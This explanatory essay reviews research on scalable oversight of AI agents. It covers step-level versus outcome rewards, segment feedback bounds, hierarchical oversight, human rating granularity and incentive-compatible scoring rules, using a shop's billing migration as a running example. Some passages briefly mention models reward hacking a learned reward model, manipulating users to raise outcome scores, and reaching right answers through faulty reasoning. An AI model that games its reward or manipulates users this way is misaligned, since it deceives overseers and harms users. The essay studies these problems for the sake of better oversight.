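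They also trained two reward models to choose the best of 96 solutions to a problem. One learned only from whether each solution reached the right answer, and the other from people's judgements of the steps. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that was wrong or that had to be undone for the solution to succeed. Every step before the mark counted as correct and every step from there on as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of their data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

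Marking only the first mistake means less reading. If the shop owner checks her six subtasks in order and stops at the first fault, she reads 4.7 of them on average and gets 2.2 bits of information. If each subtask were sound half the time, she would read about two and get about two bits. In both cases, she gets as much information per subtask read as she would by reading all six. She doesn't learn whether the later subtasks are sound, but those may depend on the faulty one anyway.

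The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, how often at least one step was wrong:

| What the model trained on | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
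| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on human-written solutions, and needed one to four tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But the model more often reached those answers by faulty reasoning. In one example, it correctly calculated how many face masks someone uses every two days, but wrote in its working that "there are 2 days in a day".

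The figures for faulty steps are uncertain because they come from only 200 solutions per model, each checked by two raters. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, counting only faults that both raters found, and 31.7%, counting faults that either rater found. The 11.4% is likewise the average of 4.8% and 18.0%. Also, the larger differences in the table come from imitating human solutions rather than from scoring steps. The reward models in the last two rows differ in what people scored, and they perform almost identically.

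Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. They trained a reward model only on final answers to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. It had apparently learned to score steps from outcomes alone, perhaps because recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer. When the researchers trained the solving model on this reward model's scores instead of on final answers, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

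The researchers warn that this result may not hold outside arithmetic. In arithmetic, a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so the final answer is good evidence of whether the steps were right. In other tasks, a bad step, such as manipulating users, can improve the outcome score.

### Competition problems in 2023

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more human labels. They trained reward models based on GPT-4 and tested how well the reward models picked a correct solution from many attempts at a competition problem. They didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

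The labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route. Before starting, each labeler had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test problems. The final training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

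The researchers mostly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. Each of these had to contain a step that the model had misjudged. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome-trained model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions to choose from grew. On recent questions from calculus, chemistry and physics exams and a mathematics competition, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%. The outcome-trained model did worse than the most common answer on all three exams, and came out ahead of it overall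 only because of the competition problems.

Lightman and colleagues point out that this was not a fair comparison. The outcome-trained model learned from a different and much larger set of solutions, selected at random, while the step-trained model learned from the convincing mistakes. To control for this, they trained small models on identical solutions and varied only the scores. Because human labels would have cost too much, the large step-trained reward model supplied them. The three sets of scores were:

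- a score for each step, from the large reward model
- one verdict on the whole solution, from the large reward model
- one verdict on the whole solution, from checking the final answer

Step scores gave the best results with every amount of training data. Verdicts from the large reward model came next, clearly ahead of answer checking.

It is debatable which kind of verdict is the right baseline. Answer checking is plain outcome supervision, but it gives full marks to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The large reward model penalises those solutions because it bases its verdict on the steps. Lightman and colleagues prefer it as the baseline because, they argue, competition problems with short answers have unusually many lucky successes, but they leave the choice to readers. Answer checking is probably the better baseline for measuring what an overseer learns without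 looking at any steps, and it makes the advantage of step scores larger. Either way, the step scores and one set of verdicts came from a model trained on step labels, and it is unclear how closely they match human judgement.

Scale and difficulty probably explain the difference from the 2022 results. Lightman and colleagues report that in their data too, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better as both amounts grow. They also note that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that an attempt failed provides little information. This matches the last row of the table of bits, where the whole-task verdict carries 0.12 bits.

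### Producing step scores without people

Hundreds of thousands of human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to score steps using outcomes. One is to stop an attempt partway, have a model finish it many times from that point, and count how often it succeeds. The success rate is some evidence of how good the steps up to that point were.

An overseer can use these success rates in two ways, only one of which is safe. Suppose an agent has to choose between two table designs, A and B, and then write a migration script. The rates come from the attempts of a reference agent, which picks each design half the time. It succeeds 60% of the time after design A, whatever script it writes, but only 30% of the time after design B, because it usually writes the wrong kind of script. With the right kind, it would succeed 80% of the time after design B, so that combination is the best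 plan.

| Plan | Sum of success rates after each step | Sum of changes in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Design A, any script | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |
| Design B, right script | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |

An agent that is rewarded with the success rate after each step will choose design A, because it gets credit for good prospects twice. An agent that is rewarded with the change in the success rate, starting from the reference agent's overall 45%, will choose design B. The changes add up to the final success rate minus the starting rate. Every plan has the same starting rate, so the plan with the largest sum is the one most likely to succeed.

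Jia and colleagues prove both points in general. Rewarding changes in the rates (the *advantage function*) preserves the best plan, whichever reference agent is used. Rewarding the rates themselves (the *Q-function*) can lower the score by at least a third of the maximum possible in some problems, although they describe this approach as widely used with language models.

Even the safe version takes a lot of computation on long jobs. Finishing the migration 20 times from each of the six points where a subtask ends would take the owner's agent 120 runs. At a true success rate of 50%, each estimate would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points, about as large as the changes the owner would want to detect.

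### DeepSeek-R1 and the case against step rewards

Some developers have gone back to rewarding outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained mainly on whether its final answers were right. The paper gives three reasons for not using a reward model that scores steps. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, they are hard to check, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained to raise the scores a reward model gives it will end up reward hacking, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing and complicates the process.

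These reasons don't contradict the 2023 results. Lightman and colleagues used step scores to choose among finished solutions, and the DeepSeek researchers also found them useful for that. They objected to using step scores as a reward in large-scale training, where they thought the benefit was too small to justify the resources it required. In the 2022 experiments, too, training on step-based scores did no better than training on the outcome-based reward model's scores. The first gave 12.9% wrong answers and the second 12.7%.

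The first reason matters less for the shop owner because her subtasks have clear end points. The second applies fully to subtasks that are hard to judge on their own, such as the table design. The third depends on whether she uses the scores only to decide what to repair or also to train or pay the agent.

### Work outside mathematics

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process feedback otherwise. Their example is computer chip design, where a developer can reward low power consumption and small area without knowing how to lay out a chip. The billing migration has no such measure on the day it finishes.

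But there is little evidence that the advantage of step scores in mathematics carries over to jobs like this. The labelled solutions in the 2022 experiments had about six steps each, and one wrong step usually made the answer wrong. An agent's work on a migration can involve hundreds of actions, many of them unnecessary but harmless. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an open question whether step supervision in mathematics will help a model find errors in fields such as medicine, law or biology, where reasoning is less orderly and people disagree more about what counts as a mistake.

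Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had either confirmed that each solution was correct or identified its errors. Most earlier research on scalable oversight had measured only whether a judge correctly accepted or rejected a solution. Recchia and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a judge may reject a bad solution for the wrong reason, and a method that relies on such judgments may fail on harder problems. In the billing job, an owner who rejects every failed migration and blames one subtask at random is always right about the migration but right about the subtask 21% of the time.

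## Choosing how large a unit to score

An overseer who scores work in parts still has to choose how many subtasks to put in each unit. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that the effect of unit size on how fast a system learns depends on the kind of score the overseer gives.

In their model, a learner makes many attempts at a job of H steps. Each attempt is divided into m segments of equal length, and the learner sees a score only at the end of each segment. The whole task gets a single score when m = 1, and every step gets a score when m = H. Each step has a value between −r_max and r_max that depends only on the current situation and the action. The learner doesn't know these values. The researchers measure performance by *regret*, the total value the learner loses over all its attempts compared with acting optimally from the start.

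### Thumbs up or thumbs down

Suppose first that the overseer gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the steps in the segment have a total value of x, then

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A segment worth 0 gets a thumbs up half the time. Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of their learning algorithm, and the bound contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / (2m)).

If H·r_max is 12, this factor is about 403 for one segment, 7.4 for three and 2.7 for six.

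This happens because long segments nearly always get the same verdict. In this example, the agent does five of the six billing subtasks well, each worth 2, and does the other in a mediocre way, worth 1. The table shows how often the segment containing the mediocre subtask gets a thumbs down.

| Segments | Factor in the bound | Thumbs down if all the work is good | Thumbs down with the mediocre subtask |
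|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 0.0006% | 0.0017% |
| 3 | 7.4 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 2.7 | 12% | 27% |

With one segment, the agent could make 100,000 attempts and get only one or two thumbs down whichever way it did the subtask, but with six segments, about a hundred attempts would reveal the difference.

A better algorithm cannot remove the problem. Du and colleagues construct cases in which every algorithm's regret grows with nearly the same exponential factor. In those cases regret also grows with the square root of m, the number of segments, so very small segments are a mistake too. When H·r_max is 12, the product of the two factors is 403 for one segment, 13 for three and 7 for six. It is lowest at twelve segments and rises slowly after that. With smaller segments, each thumbs-up or thumbs-down is about as noisy as before but covers less work, so it is harder to tell a good segment from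 a slightly worse one.

The billing job as described so far doesn't have this problem, because a whole-task check passes about half the time and the verdict is hard to predict. The exponential factor matters when good and bad steps add up to a total far from the point where the overseer would be unsure whether to approve. An owner who notices that she approves everything could raise her standard, but in the model the standard is fixed.

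### Numerical scores

Now suppose the learner sees a number for each segment, equal to the sum of that segment's step values plus noise. The number of segments then hardly matters, because it affects the upper bound only through a logarithm and doesn't appear in the lower bound. More segments give the learner more numbers, but each number covers fewer steps and gives less information about the total, and these two effects cancel.

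This fits Jia and colleagues' earlier result that a learner can work out step scores from totals. It is also consistent with the direction problem, in which totals were nearly useless to a learner that had to explore. The bounds here grow with the number of possible actions, and that problem has hundreds of millions of them.

Du and colleagues tested both results in small simulations, running each algorithm 20 times. Each simulated job had 100 steps, divided into between 1 and 100 segments, with r_max set to 0.5. With thumbs scores, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose, especially between 1 and 20. With sum scores, regret stayed almost level, dipping slightly when there were many segments. The jobs had only nine possible situations for thumbs and three for sums, and no people gave scores.

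The bounds also assume that the overseer judges long segments as well as short ones. Real overseers generally don't, which is part of why scalable oversight is needed. Still, the kind of score matters as much as the size of the unit. If the owner can only approve or reject, she should avoid very long units. If she can reliably score the whole migration with a number, such as the total billing errors in its first month, giving each part its own number may not help the agent learn much faster.

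### Judging the plan as well as the pieces

*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that the overseer can't reliably judge anything above a certain length. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one part of a system chooses a series of goals and other parts carry them out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, suggested this approach as a route to scalable oversight.

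Suppose the billing agent pursues six goals and takes ten steps towards each. In Yan and Lipton's model the owner can judge the ten steps towards one goal, or the list of six goals, but never all 60 steps at once.

If the overseer gives numerical scores, she only needs to score the steps. The system adds up the scores it earns on the way to each goal and uses these totals to learn which goals to choose. Yan and Lipton prove that its total regret is roughly the sum of its regrets on the separate pieces. Leike and colleagues had left open whether mistakes would grow from one level to the next, and in this model they only add up.

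The result depends on a large bonus for finishing each piece in the agreed state. Without it, the agent could score well on the migration script and leave the database in a format that the payment code can't read. The bonus must be at least twice the highest score the whole job can earn. If each of the 60 steps earns at most one point, the bonus must be at least 120 points. The ten steps in a piece earn at most ten points, so the agent never gains by finishing a piece in the wrong state.

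Comparisons give less information than numerical scores. Suppose the owner only says which of two attempts is better. She compares two ways of moving all the accounts at once, then two ways of moving the wholesale accounts first. She now knows the better version of each plan but not which plan is better. Yan and Lipton show that in some problems, no number of such comparisons reduces the system's loss unless someone also compares the plans.

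The owner can compare plans by asking how each would turn out given the agent's present skill, which requires her to track that skill as it improves. Or she can imagine that the agent carries out every piece perfectly, which is easier but biases her answers and so slows learning. To halve the error that comes from too few comparisons of the pieces, the system needs four times as many comparisons if she judges by present skill, and 16 times as many if she imagines perfection. If the comparisons of the pieces cover everything that distinguishes the plans, she doesn't need to compare plans.

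These proofs assume that somebody has supplied the goals and that the agent can reach each one with certainty. Yan and Lipton prove only that the system will do nearly as well as those goals allow.

### How well people judge small and large units

Both papers represent the overseer as a formula. Studies of people rating long texts show that smaller units improve some judgements and worsen others.

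*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) asked freelancers to rate how faithful 120 summaries were to their sources. In one version, three people each rated the whole summary. In the other, three people marked every clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the score was the share of faithful clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters of the same story summary was 18.5 points for whole-summary ratings and 6.8 for clause ratings. For summaries of biomedical articles, it fell from about 12 points to between 7 and 9.

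Part of this improvement arises because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single rating. For the stories, the two kinds of rating also came from different people. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so the improvement was in precision.

Rating clauses is slow, but raters speed up as they get to know the source. The typical clause took 41 seconds, while the first five clauses of a summary took 116 seconds each. Marking a random half of the clauses produced similar rankings of the summaries, with a standard deviation 30 to 40% higher. Krishna and colleagues warn that such a sample may miss the problem in a text with very few errors. Owners whose agents are mostly reliable will usually be checking texts like that.

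Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, repeated the comparison with six physicians, who rated 300 answers to real patients' questions. A physician or one of two AI models wrote each answer. The figures below measure how much the raters agreed, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. The sentence ratings have two figures because the researchers summarised them in two ways.

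| Question about the answer | Rating the whole answer | Rating single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

A rater can check a fact from a single sentence, but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether the sentence is relevant. Raters agreed poorly on risks either way, probably because they had to think of warnings that the answer left out. Similarly, the shop owner can check the date on a single converted invoice, but she should look at the whole migration to judge whether it meets the shop's needs.

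Higher agreement doesn't prove that the physicians were more accurate. When they rated sentences, they marked almost everything correct, which makes agreement easy. Physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. These were the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook brevity for a lack of substance. But the researchers also say that sentence ratings may miss errors that span sentences, such as an inconsistent dosage.

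The physicians took 460 seconds per answer to rate up to six sentences, compared with 239 seconds to rate the whole answer. Ratings of three sentences correlated strongly with ratings of six, and the researchers estimate that rating three would take about as long as rating the whole answer.

Neither study measured whether people miss more planted errors when they judge a whole text. Krishna and colleagues did plant errors in single clauses, and raters classified 93% of the altered and unaltered clauses correctly, but nobody rated whole summaries for comparison. The choice of raters may matter more than the size of the unit. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) compares ways of marking errors in translations. When the researchers reran an existing scheme, their raters marked about a seventh as many errors per passage as the raters in an earlier campaign had. A second pass could catch some of what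 the first one missed, but it can take nearly as long. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), re-annotating the output of automatic systems took only 12% less time than the initial annotation for Chinese–English, and 2% less for English–German.

### Rewarding language models by step, turn or whole job

Scoring errors do more damage when the scores are used to train a language model, because the model learns from the errors too. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards at three sizes for an AI agent that uses tools while talking to a user. A *step* is a single action, such as a call to a search tool. A *turn* is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

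An AI judge checked the agent's work against a list of yes-or-no questions for each turn. The researchers assigned the resulting reward to single steps, to turns or to the whole conversation. Step rewards produced the fastest early progress, followed by turn rewards. But training later collapsed with both, earlier and more severely with step rewards. The agent that received one reward per conversation kept improving.

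Zhang and colleagues blame noise in the judge's answers. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above average. One wrong answer from the judge barely changes a conversation's average score, but it can reverse the ranking of two attempts at a single step. The researchers therefore recommend being "Sparse in assignment; Dense in criteria", which means asking many detailed questions and giving one combined reward. They expect that rewards for single steps may become workable with a more reliable judge.

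*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adding up the scores for turns into one reward at the end and paying each turn its own. So the shop owner could inspect all six subtasks, use the six verdicts to decide on repairs, and still train the agent on their total. (Whether to pay anything at all when one subtask fails is a separate question about incentives.)

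Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a small model scored 35.6 on multi-turn tasks after training on whole-conversation rewards and 33.0 after training on turn rewards. On two other sets of tasks, the scores differed by less than a point. The researchers call their turn rewards naive because they didn't compare each turn with the average for other attempts, so this is weak evidence against turn rewards in general.

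Finer rewards did better in *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time* (2026), which scored the agent on the state of the drawing after each part. *SeekJudge* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. Adding step scores to a whole-task score raised their success on test tasks in a presentation program from 33.6% to 38.8%, which supports combining the two. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes another combination, in which early turns earn a reward for their own quality plus a share of the final result, and rewards for later turns depend mostly on the final result.

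These experiments use different models, tasks and judges, so they don't identify a best unit size. They suggest that finer rewards are safer when the intermediate scores are reliable, and that keeping a score for the whole helps. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers still mostly evaluate such agents by whether they complete the whole task, which reveals little about how finer rewards change the intermediate work.

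### A review budget for the billing job

The review also takes the owner's time. Suppose she needs 120 minutes to read the agent's work, or 20 per subtask, however she groups the subtasks, and another 10 minutes for each verdict. The review then takes 130 minutes with one verdict, 150 with three and 180 with six.

But she also has to locate the faults. Suppose that when a unit with several subtasks fails, she rereads all of it, at 20 minutes per subtask. When a unit of one subtask fails, she already knows where to look. If each subtask is sound with probability 0.9, the average costs in minutes are:

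| Units | Reading | Verdicts | Rereading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of six subtasks | 120 | 10 | 56 | 186 |
| Three units of two | 120 | 30 | 23 | 173 |
| Six units of one | 120 | 60 | 0 | 180 |

Three units are cheapest here, though the differences are small. The result changes with the quality of the agent's work:

| Chance that each subtask is sound | One unit | Three units | Six units |
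|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 137 | 152 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 186 | 173 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 248 | 240 | 180 |

An owner with a very reliable agent should score the whole task once and accept an occasional long search for failed subtasks. If the agent fails half its subtasks, she will almost certainly have to search, so she should score each subtask from the start.

The time each verdict takes matters too. Her six verdicts make the review 38% longer than one verdict does, while the physicians took 92% longer to rate sentences than to rate the whole answer. If each of her verdicts took 30 minutes, then at a reliability of 0.9 one unit would take the least time, at 206 minutes compared with 233 for three and 300 for six. The time estimates also assume a single reader. If three engineers each reviewed one unit, each would have to learn the background first, like the raters who were slow on their first five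 clauses.

### Equal cuts and natural boundaries

Du and colleagues cut every job into equal segments and leave unequal ones for future work. Equal cuts can separate actions that belong together. In an example from *HISR* (2026), an agent in a simulated household opens a fridge in one turn and takes out a bowl in the next. It opens the fridge only to get the bowl. Rewarding each turn separately undervalued the crucial step of picking up the bowl. The researchers therefore had a language model merge consecutive turns that served the same goal, and they gave more weight to the segments that mattered most.

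Equal segments can also produce uninformative scores. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that if a model's reasoning is cut into short, equal segments, its chance of success may be the same at the end of a segment as at the start, so the model learns nothing from the score. The paper instead ends a segment after a fixed number of tokens (roughly, words) that the model had given a low probability, because its chance of success is more likely to change at those points. For agents, *TRACE* (2026) ends segments where the agent calls a tool.

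Scores can become meaningless when the units are too small. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) gives an illustrative example using a text with repeated sentences. A reward model that scored single tokens still gave high scores to some tokens in the repetitions, while one that scored meaningful segments gave the repeated sentences consistently low scores. This is only one example, but it shows why a unit should be large enough for the overseer to see what is wrong with it.

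In the billing job, three equal units would pair the table design with the script, the old records with the payment code, and the tests with the rollback procedure. The owner would miss the clash over dates, because the script and the payment code are in different units. The first four subtasks depend on one another in a loop, so it is more natural to put them in one unit and make the tests and the rollback procedure a unit each. The owner still gives three verdicts, but she can send an invoice through the whole first unit.

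Suppose clashes occur only among those four subtasks, with a 1% chance for each of the six pairs, and that she notices a clash only if both subtasks are in the same unit. The equal cut leaves four of the six pairs unchecked, so a clash goes unnoticed in about 4% of migrations. The natural cut leaves none unchecked but takes her about seven minutes longer on average, because she has more to reread when the large unit fails. The extra time is worthwhile if an unnoticed clash would take her more than about three hours to sort out, and months of payments taken on the wrong day would surely take longer.

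## Setting rewards so that the worker takes care over every part

After choosing which units to score, the owner has to decide how the scores affect the worker's reward. Informative scores can still motivate the worker poorly, and Zhu (2018) considers the difference between informing and motivating important for the design of monitoring. Most of the theory concerns people, who have other uses for their time, so suppose for now that the owner has hired a human contractor to do the six subtasks.

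### Paying for the parts that are easy to measure

Suppose she can count how many old records he converts correctly, but she can't measure how well the new tables will suit the shop in later years. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, show that paying him per record can then be worse than paying a flat fee, even though it rewards at least some of the work.

One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test results. Critics say teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat a worker's attention as a single supply that he can divide among tasks as he likes. They also assume that people don't dislike all work and will do a certain amount for a fixed wage.

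Suppose the contractor is happy to work ten hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides them. The value of the job is the hours he spends on the records multiplied by the hours he spends on the tables. The owner asks for five hours on each, which gives a value of 25. If she adds a small payment for each correct record, only work on the records earns him extra, so he spends all his time on them. He may even work an eleventh hour, but the value of the job falls to zero because he spends no time on the tables. The flat fee is best here, however accurately she can count the correct records.

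The result is less extreme if extra work on one task takes only some attention from the other. The best pay rate for the measured task is then

(B₁ − s·B₂) / (1 + r·σ²·k).

B₁ is the value to the owner of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and s is the number of hours taken from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. In the denominator, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and k is how much the pay rate must rise to get one more hour.

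Suppose another hour on the records is worth $30, another hour on the tables is worth $20, and each extra hour on the records takes half an hour from the tables. The numerator is then 30 − 10, or 20. If an hour on the tables is instead worth $80, the numerator becomes 30 − 40, or −10, and the owner shouldn't pay for records at all. But if work on the records makes the tables easier to design, s is negative and she should pay more for records than she otherwise would.

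Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work by how easily it can be measured. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong performance pay, and the rest to another, with little or no performance pay. The owner could hire one contractor to convert the records and another to design the tables, if the two jobs can be done separately.

The theory fits some familiar contracts, though these don't rule out other explanations. Fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of similar company-owned stores usually get no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom think a manager with strong sales incentives would neglect the store's long-term value, which in a franchise belongs to the franchisee.

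### The smallest reward that makes care worthwhile

Now suppose the owner can test every subtask but has a limited amount to pay. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, study this problem for a teacher who sets several tasks and can't see how hard a student works. She can ask only one yes-or-no question about each task, and both answers are equally likely. Working on a task has a cost c for the student and gives him the answer with probability p. Otherwise he learns nothing about it. His total score must lie between 0 and 1, on the same scale as the cost.

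In the billing job, the owner might ask whether any old invoice is in a foreign currency. The contractor would have to look through the records to know.

Suppose a right answer to one question earns R and a wrong answer earns nothing. A student who does no work guesses and expects R/2. If he works, he expects

pR + (1 − p)R/2 − c.

Working is worthwhile if this is at least R/2, so pR/2 must be at least c. The smallest sufficient reward is therefore

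R = 2c/p.

The factor of 2 arises because a guess is right half the time. No rule can achieve the same result with a lower maximum score, because a student who knows nothing can always guess and get at least half the maximum on average. The teacher can also offer R/2 for the answer "don't know", so that the student has no reason to guess.

This makes it a *proper scoring rule*, which is a formula for scoring predictions under which an honest prediction earns the highest expected score. (An overseer can use such rules for other predictions too, such as how long a subtask will take.)

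### Adding up rewards or paying for the whole

With c = 0.1 and p = 1, a teacher who scores each task separately must offer 0.2 per task, so a total reward of 1 is enough to motivate work on five tasks. If she gives the whole reward only when every answer is right, it is enough for nine. A student who works on all nine expects a net gain of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Skipping one task saves him 0.1 in effort but halves his chance of the reward, and guessing all nine answers succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. With ten tasks, the effort cancels out the reward, so he does better to guess.

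The all-or-nothing reward covers more tasks because the student loses the whole reward of 1 if he gets any of them wrong. But it works badly when careful work can fail. With p = 0.8, careful work gives him the answer 80% of the time and he guesses right on half of the rest, so he gets each question right with probability 0.9. Separate scoring then needs a reward of 0.25 per task, so a total of 1 covers four tasks. The all-or-nothing reward covers five, since careful work on all five earns him 0.9⁵ − 0.5, or about 0.09, after subtracting his effort, while guessing on all five earns 0.03.

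A reward of 1 for getting every answer right is too small to justify working on six tasks. A student who worked on all six would get every answer right only 53% of the time, so he would expect a reward of 0.53 for effort equivalent to losing 0.6. The odds of a sound billing migration are the same, so if care costs the contractor a tenth of the fee per subtask, an owner who pays only for a perfect migration would be offering him a bad deal.

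She can fix this by letting the student skip some questions without losing reward. In *threshold scoring*, he can answer "don't know", but any wrong answer reduces his total to 0. He gets 1 if he answers at least η questions correctly. If he answers only k correctly, where k is less than η, he gets 1/2^(η − k), which is what he could expect from guessing the remaining η − k answers. The all-or-nothing reward is the case in which η equals the number of tasks.

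With six tasks and η = 5, a student who works on all six expects 0.80 − 0.60, or 0.20, and one who skips a task expects 0.09. The contractor would now take care over all six subtasks. With c = 0.1, the rules cover the following numbers of tasks:

| Rule | p = 1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, added up | 5 | 4 |
| Full reward only if every answer is right | 9 | 5 |
| Threshold scoring with the best threshold | 9 | 8 (with η = 6) |

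Noise therefore does most of its damage to rewards that allow no failures.

### Long jobs and rare discoveries

Hartline and colleagues' other type of rule is *truncated separate scoring*. The teacher adds up the separate scores, subtracts a fixed amount, and keeps the result between 0 and the maximum.

Suppose there are 100 questions, and working on one always finds the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.009 of reward. Simply adding up rewards for right answers requires 0.018 per question, so a maximum total of 1 covers only 55 questions. It also wastes about half the reward range, because a student who guesses every answer still gets about 50 right. Suppose the teacher instead gives 0.02 for each right answer, subtracts 1 from the total, and counts negative totals as 0. A student who works on all 100 questions then gets 1, which leaves 0.1 after subtracting 0.9 for effort. This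 is better than guessing every answer, which earns 0.04 on average.

This works well when there are many questions that each take little effort, so that luck averages out. When work seldom reveals an answer, it is better to set a threshold of one, so that a single known answer earns the full reward. Suppose the effort of working on a task is equivalent to losing 0.03 of reward, and the work reveals the answer only 10% of the time. If tasks are scored separately, each needs a reward of 0.6 to make the work worthwhile, so a total reward of 1 covers only one task. With a threshold of one, where answering "don't know" to everything earns 0.5, the student works on five tasks. He stops there because a sixth would add slightly less than 0.03 to his expected score.

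Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two rules always gets the teacher at least 1/1091 of the value she could get from the best possible rule. This guarantee is very weak for any particular job, but it matters because the fraction doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows. Finding the exact best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large jobs.

The examples so far assume that the student decides in advance which tasks to work on. If he does them in order, he can react to what he finds. With the all-or-nothing reward for five tasks and p = 0.8, the first task reveals nothing one time in five. The effort of continuing would then outweigh his expected gain, so he guesses the rest.

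Slack creates a different problem, because the worker can stop trying once he reaches the threshold. If he needs six right answers out of eight, he has them after six tasks 26% of the time, and then he ignores the last two. Adding up separate scores avoids both problems, because the reward for each task doesn't depend on the others. Hartline and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for students who work in order, with a factor of 561.

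### When one decision covers every part

Someone who reviews work often makes a single decision about effort. A student who marks a classmate's assignment against a list of criteria either reads it carefully or doesn't, and that choice affects all his marks. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) study how to reward such students when the teacher can compare their marks with her own. They did so because standard scoring rules had worked badly in this setting.

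The usual method scores every criterion and adds up the results. Suppose there are n criteria, each equally likely to be met or not, and careful reading reveals the truth about each with probability 1/n. If the total lies between 0 and 1, each criterion is worth at most 1/n. Knowing the truth about a criterion instead of guessing adds half of that. Over all n criteria, reading therefore adds

n × (1/n) × (1/(2n)) = 1/(2n).

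Li and colleagues' rule scores only the criterion on which the student expects to do best. Reading then adds 1/2 whenever it reveals the truth about at least one criterion, so on average it adds

½ × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ).

| Number of criteria | Gain from reading, all scores added up | Gain from reading, best criterion only |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

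Adding criteria weakens the usual incentive almost to nothing but hardly changes the incentive from scoring only the best criterion. In every case Li and colleagues study, this method provides at least an eighth of the strongest possible incentive. To use it, the teacher needs to know only the average mark for each criterion.

The rule rewards surprising findings more. Suppose the owner knows that 90% of subtasks are sound and asks a second person to review the six subtasks. The reviewer chooses one subtask for the owner to judge him on. If he calls it faulty, he scores 1 if he is right and 0.44 if he is wrong. If he calls it sound, he scores 0.56 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. A reviewer who has read nothing can expect 0.5 either way. He scores 0.5 more than that for finding a real fault, but only 0.06 more for confirming that a subtask is sound.

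It would be a mistake to let the contractor choose one subtask and pay him by its score. He can decide how much care to take over each subtask, so he would do only one well and choose that one. This is why Hartline and colleagues' threshold rule requires several right answers when effort is a separate choice for each task.

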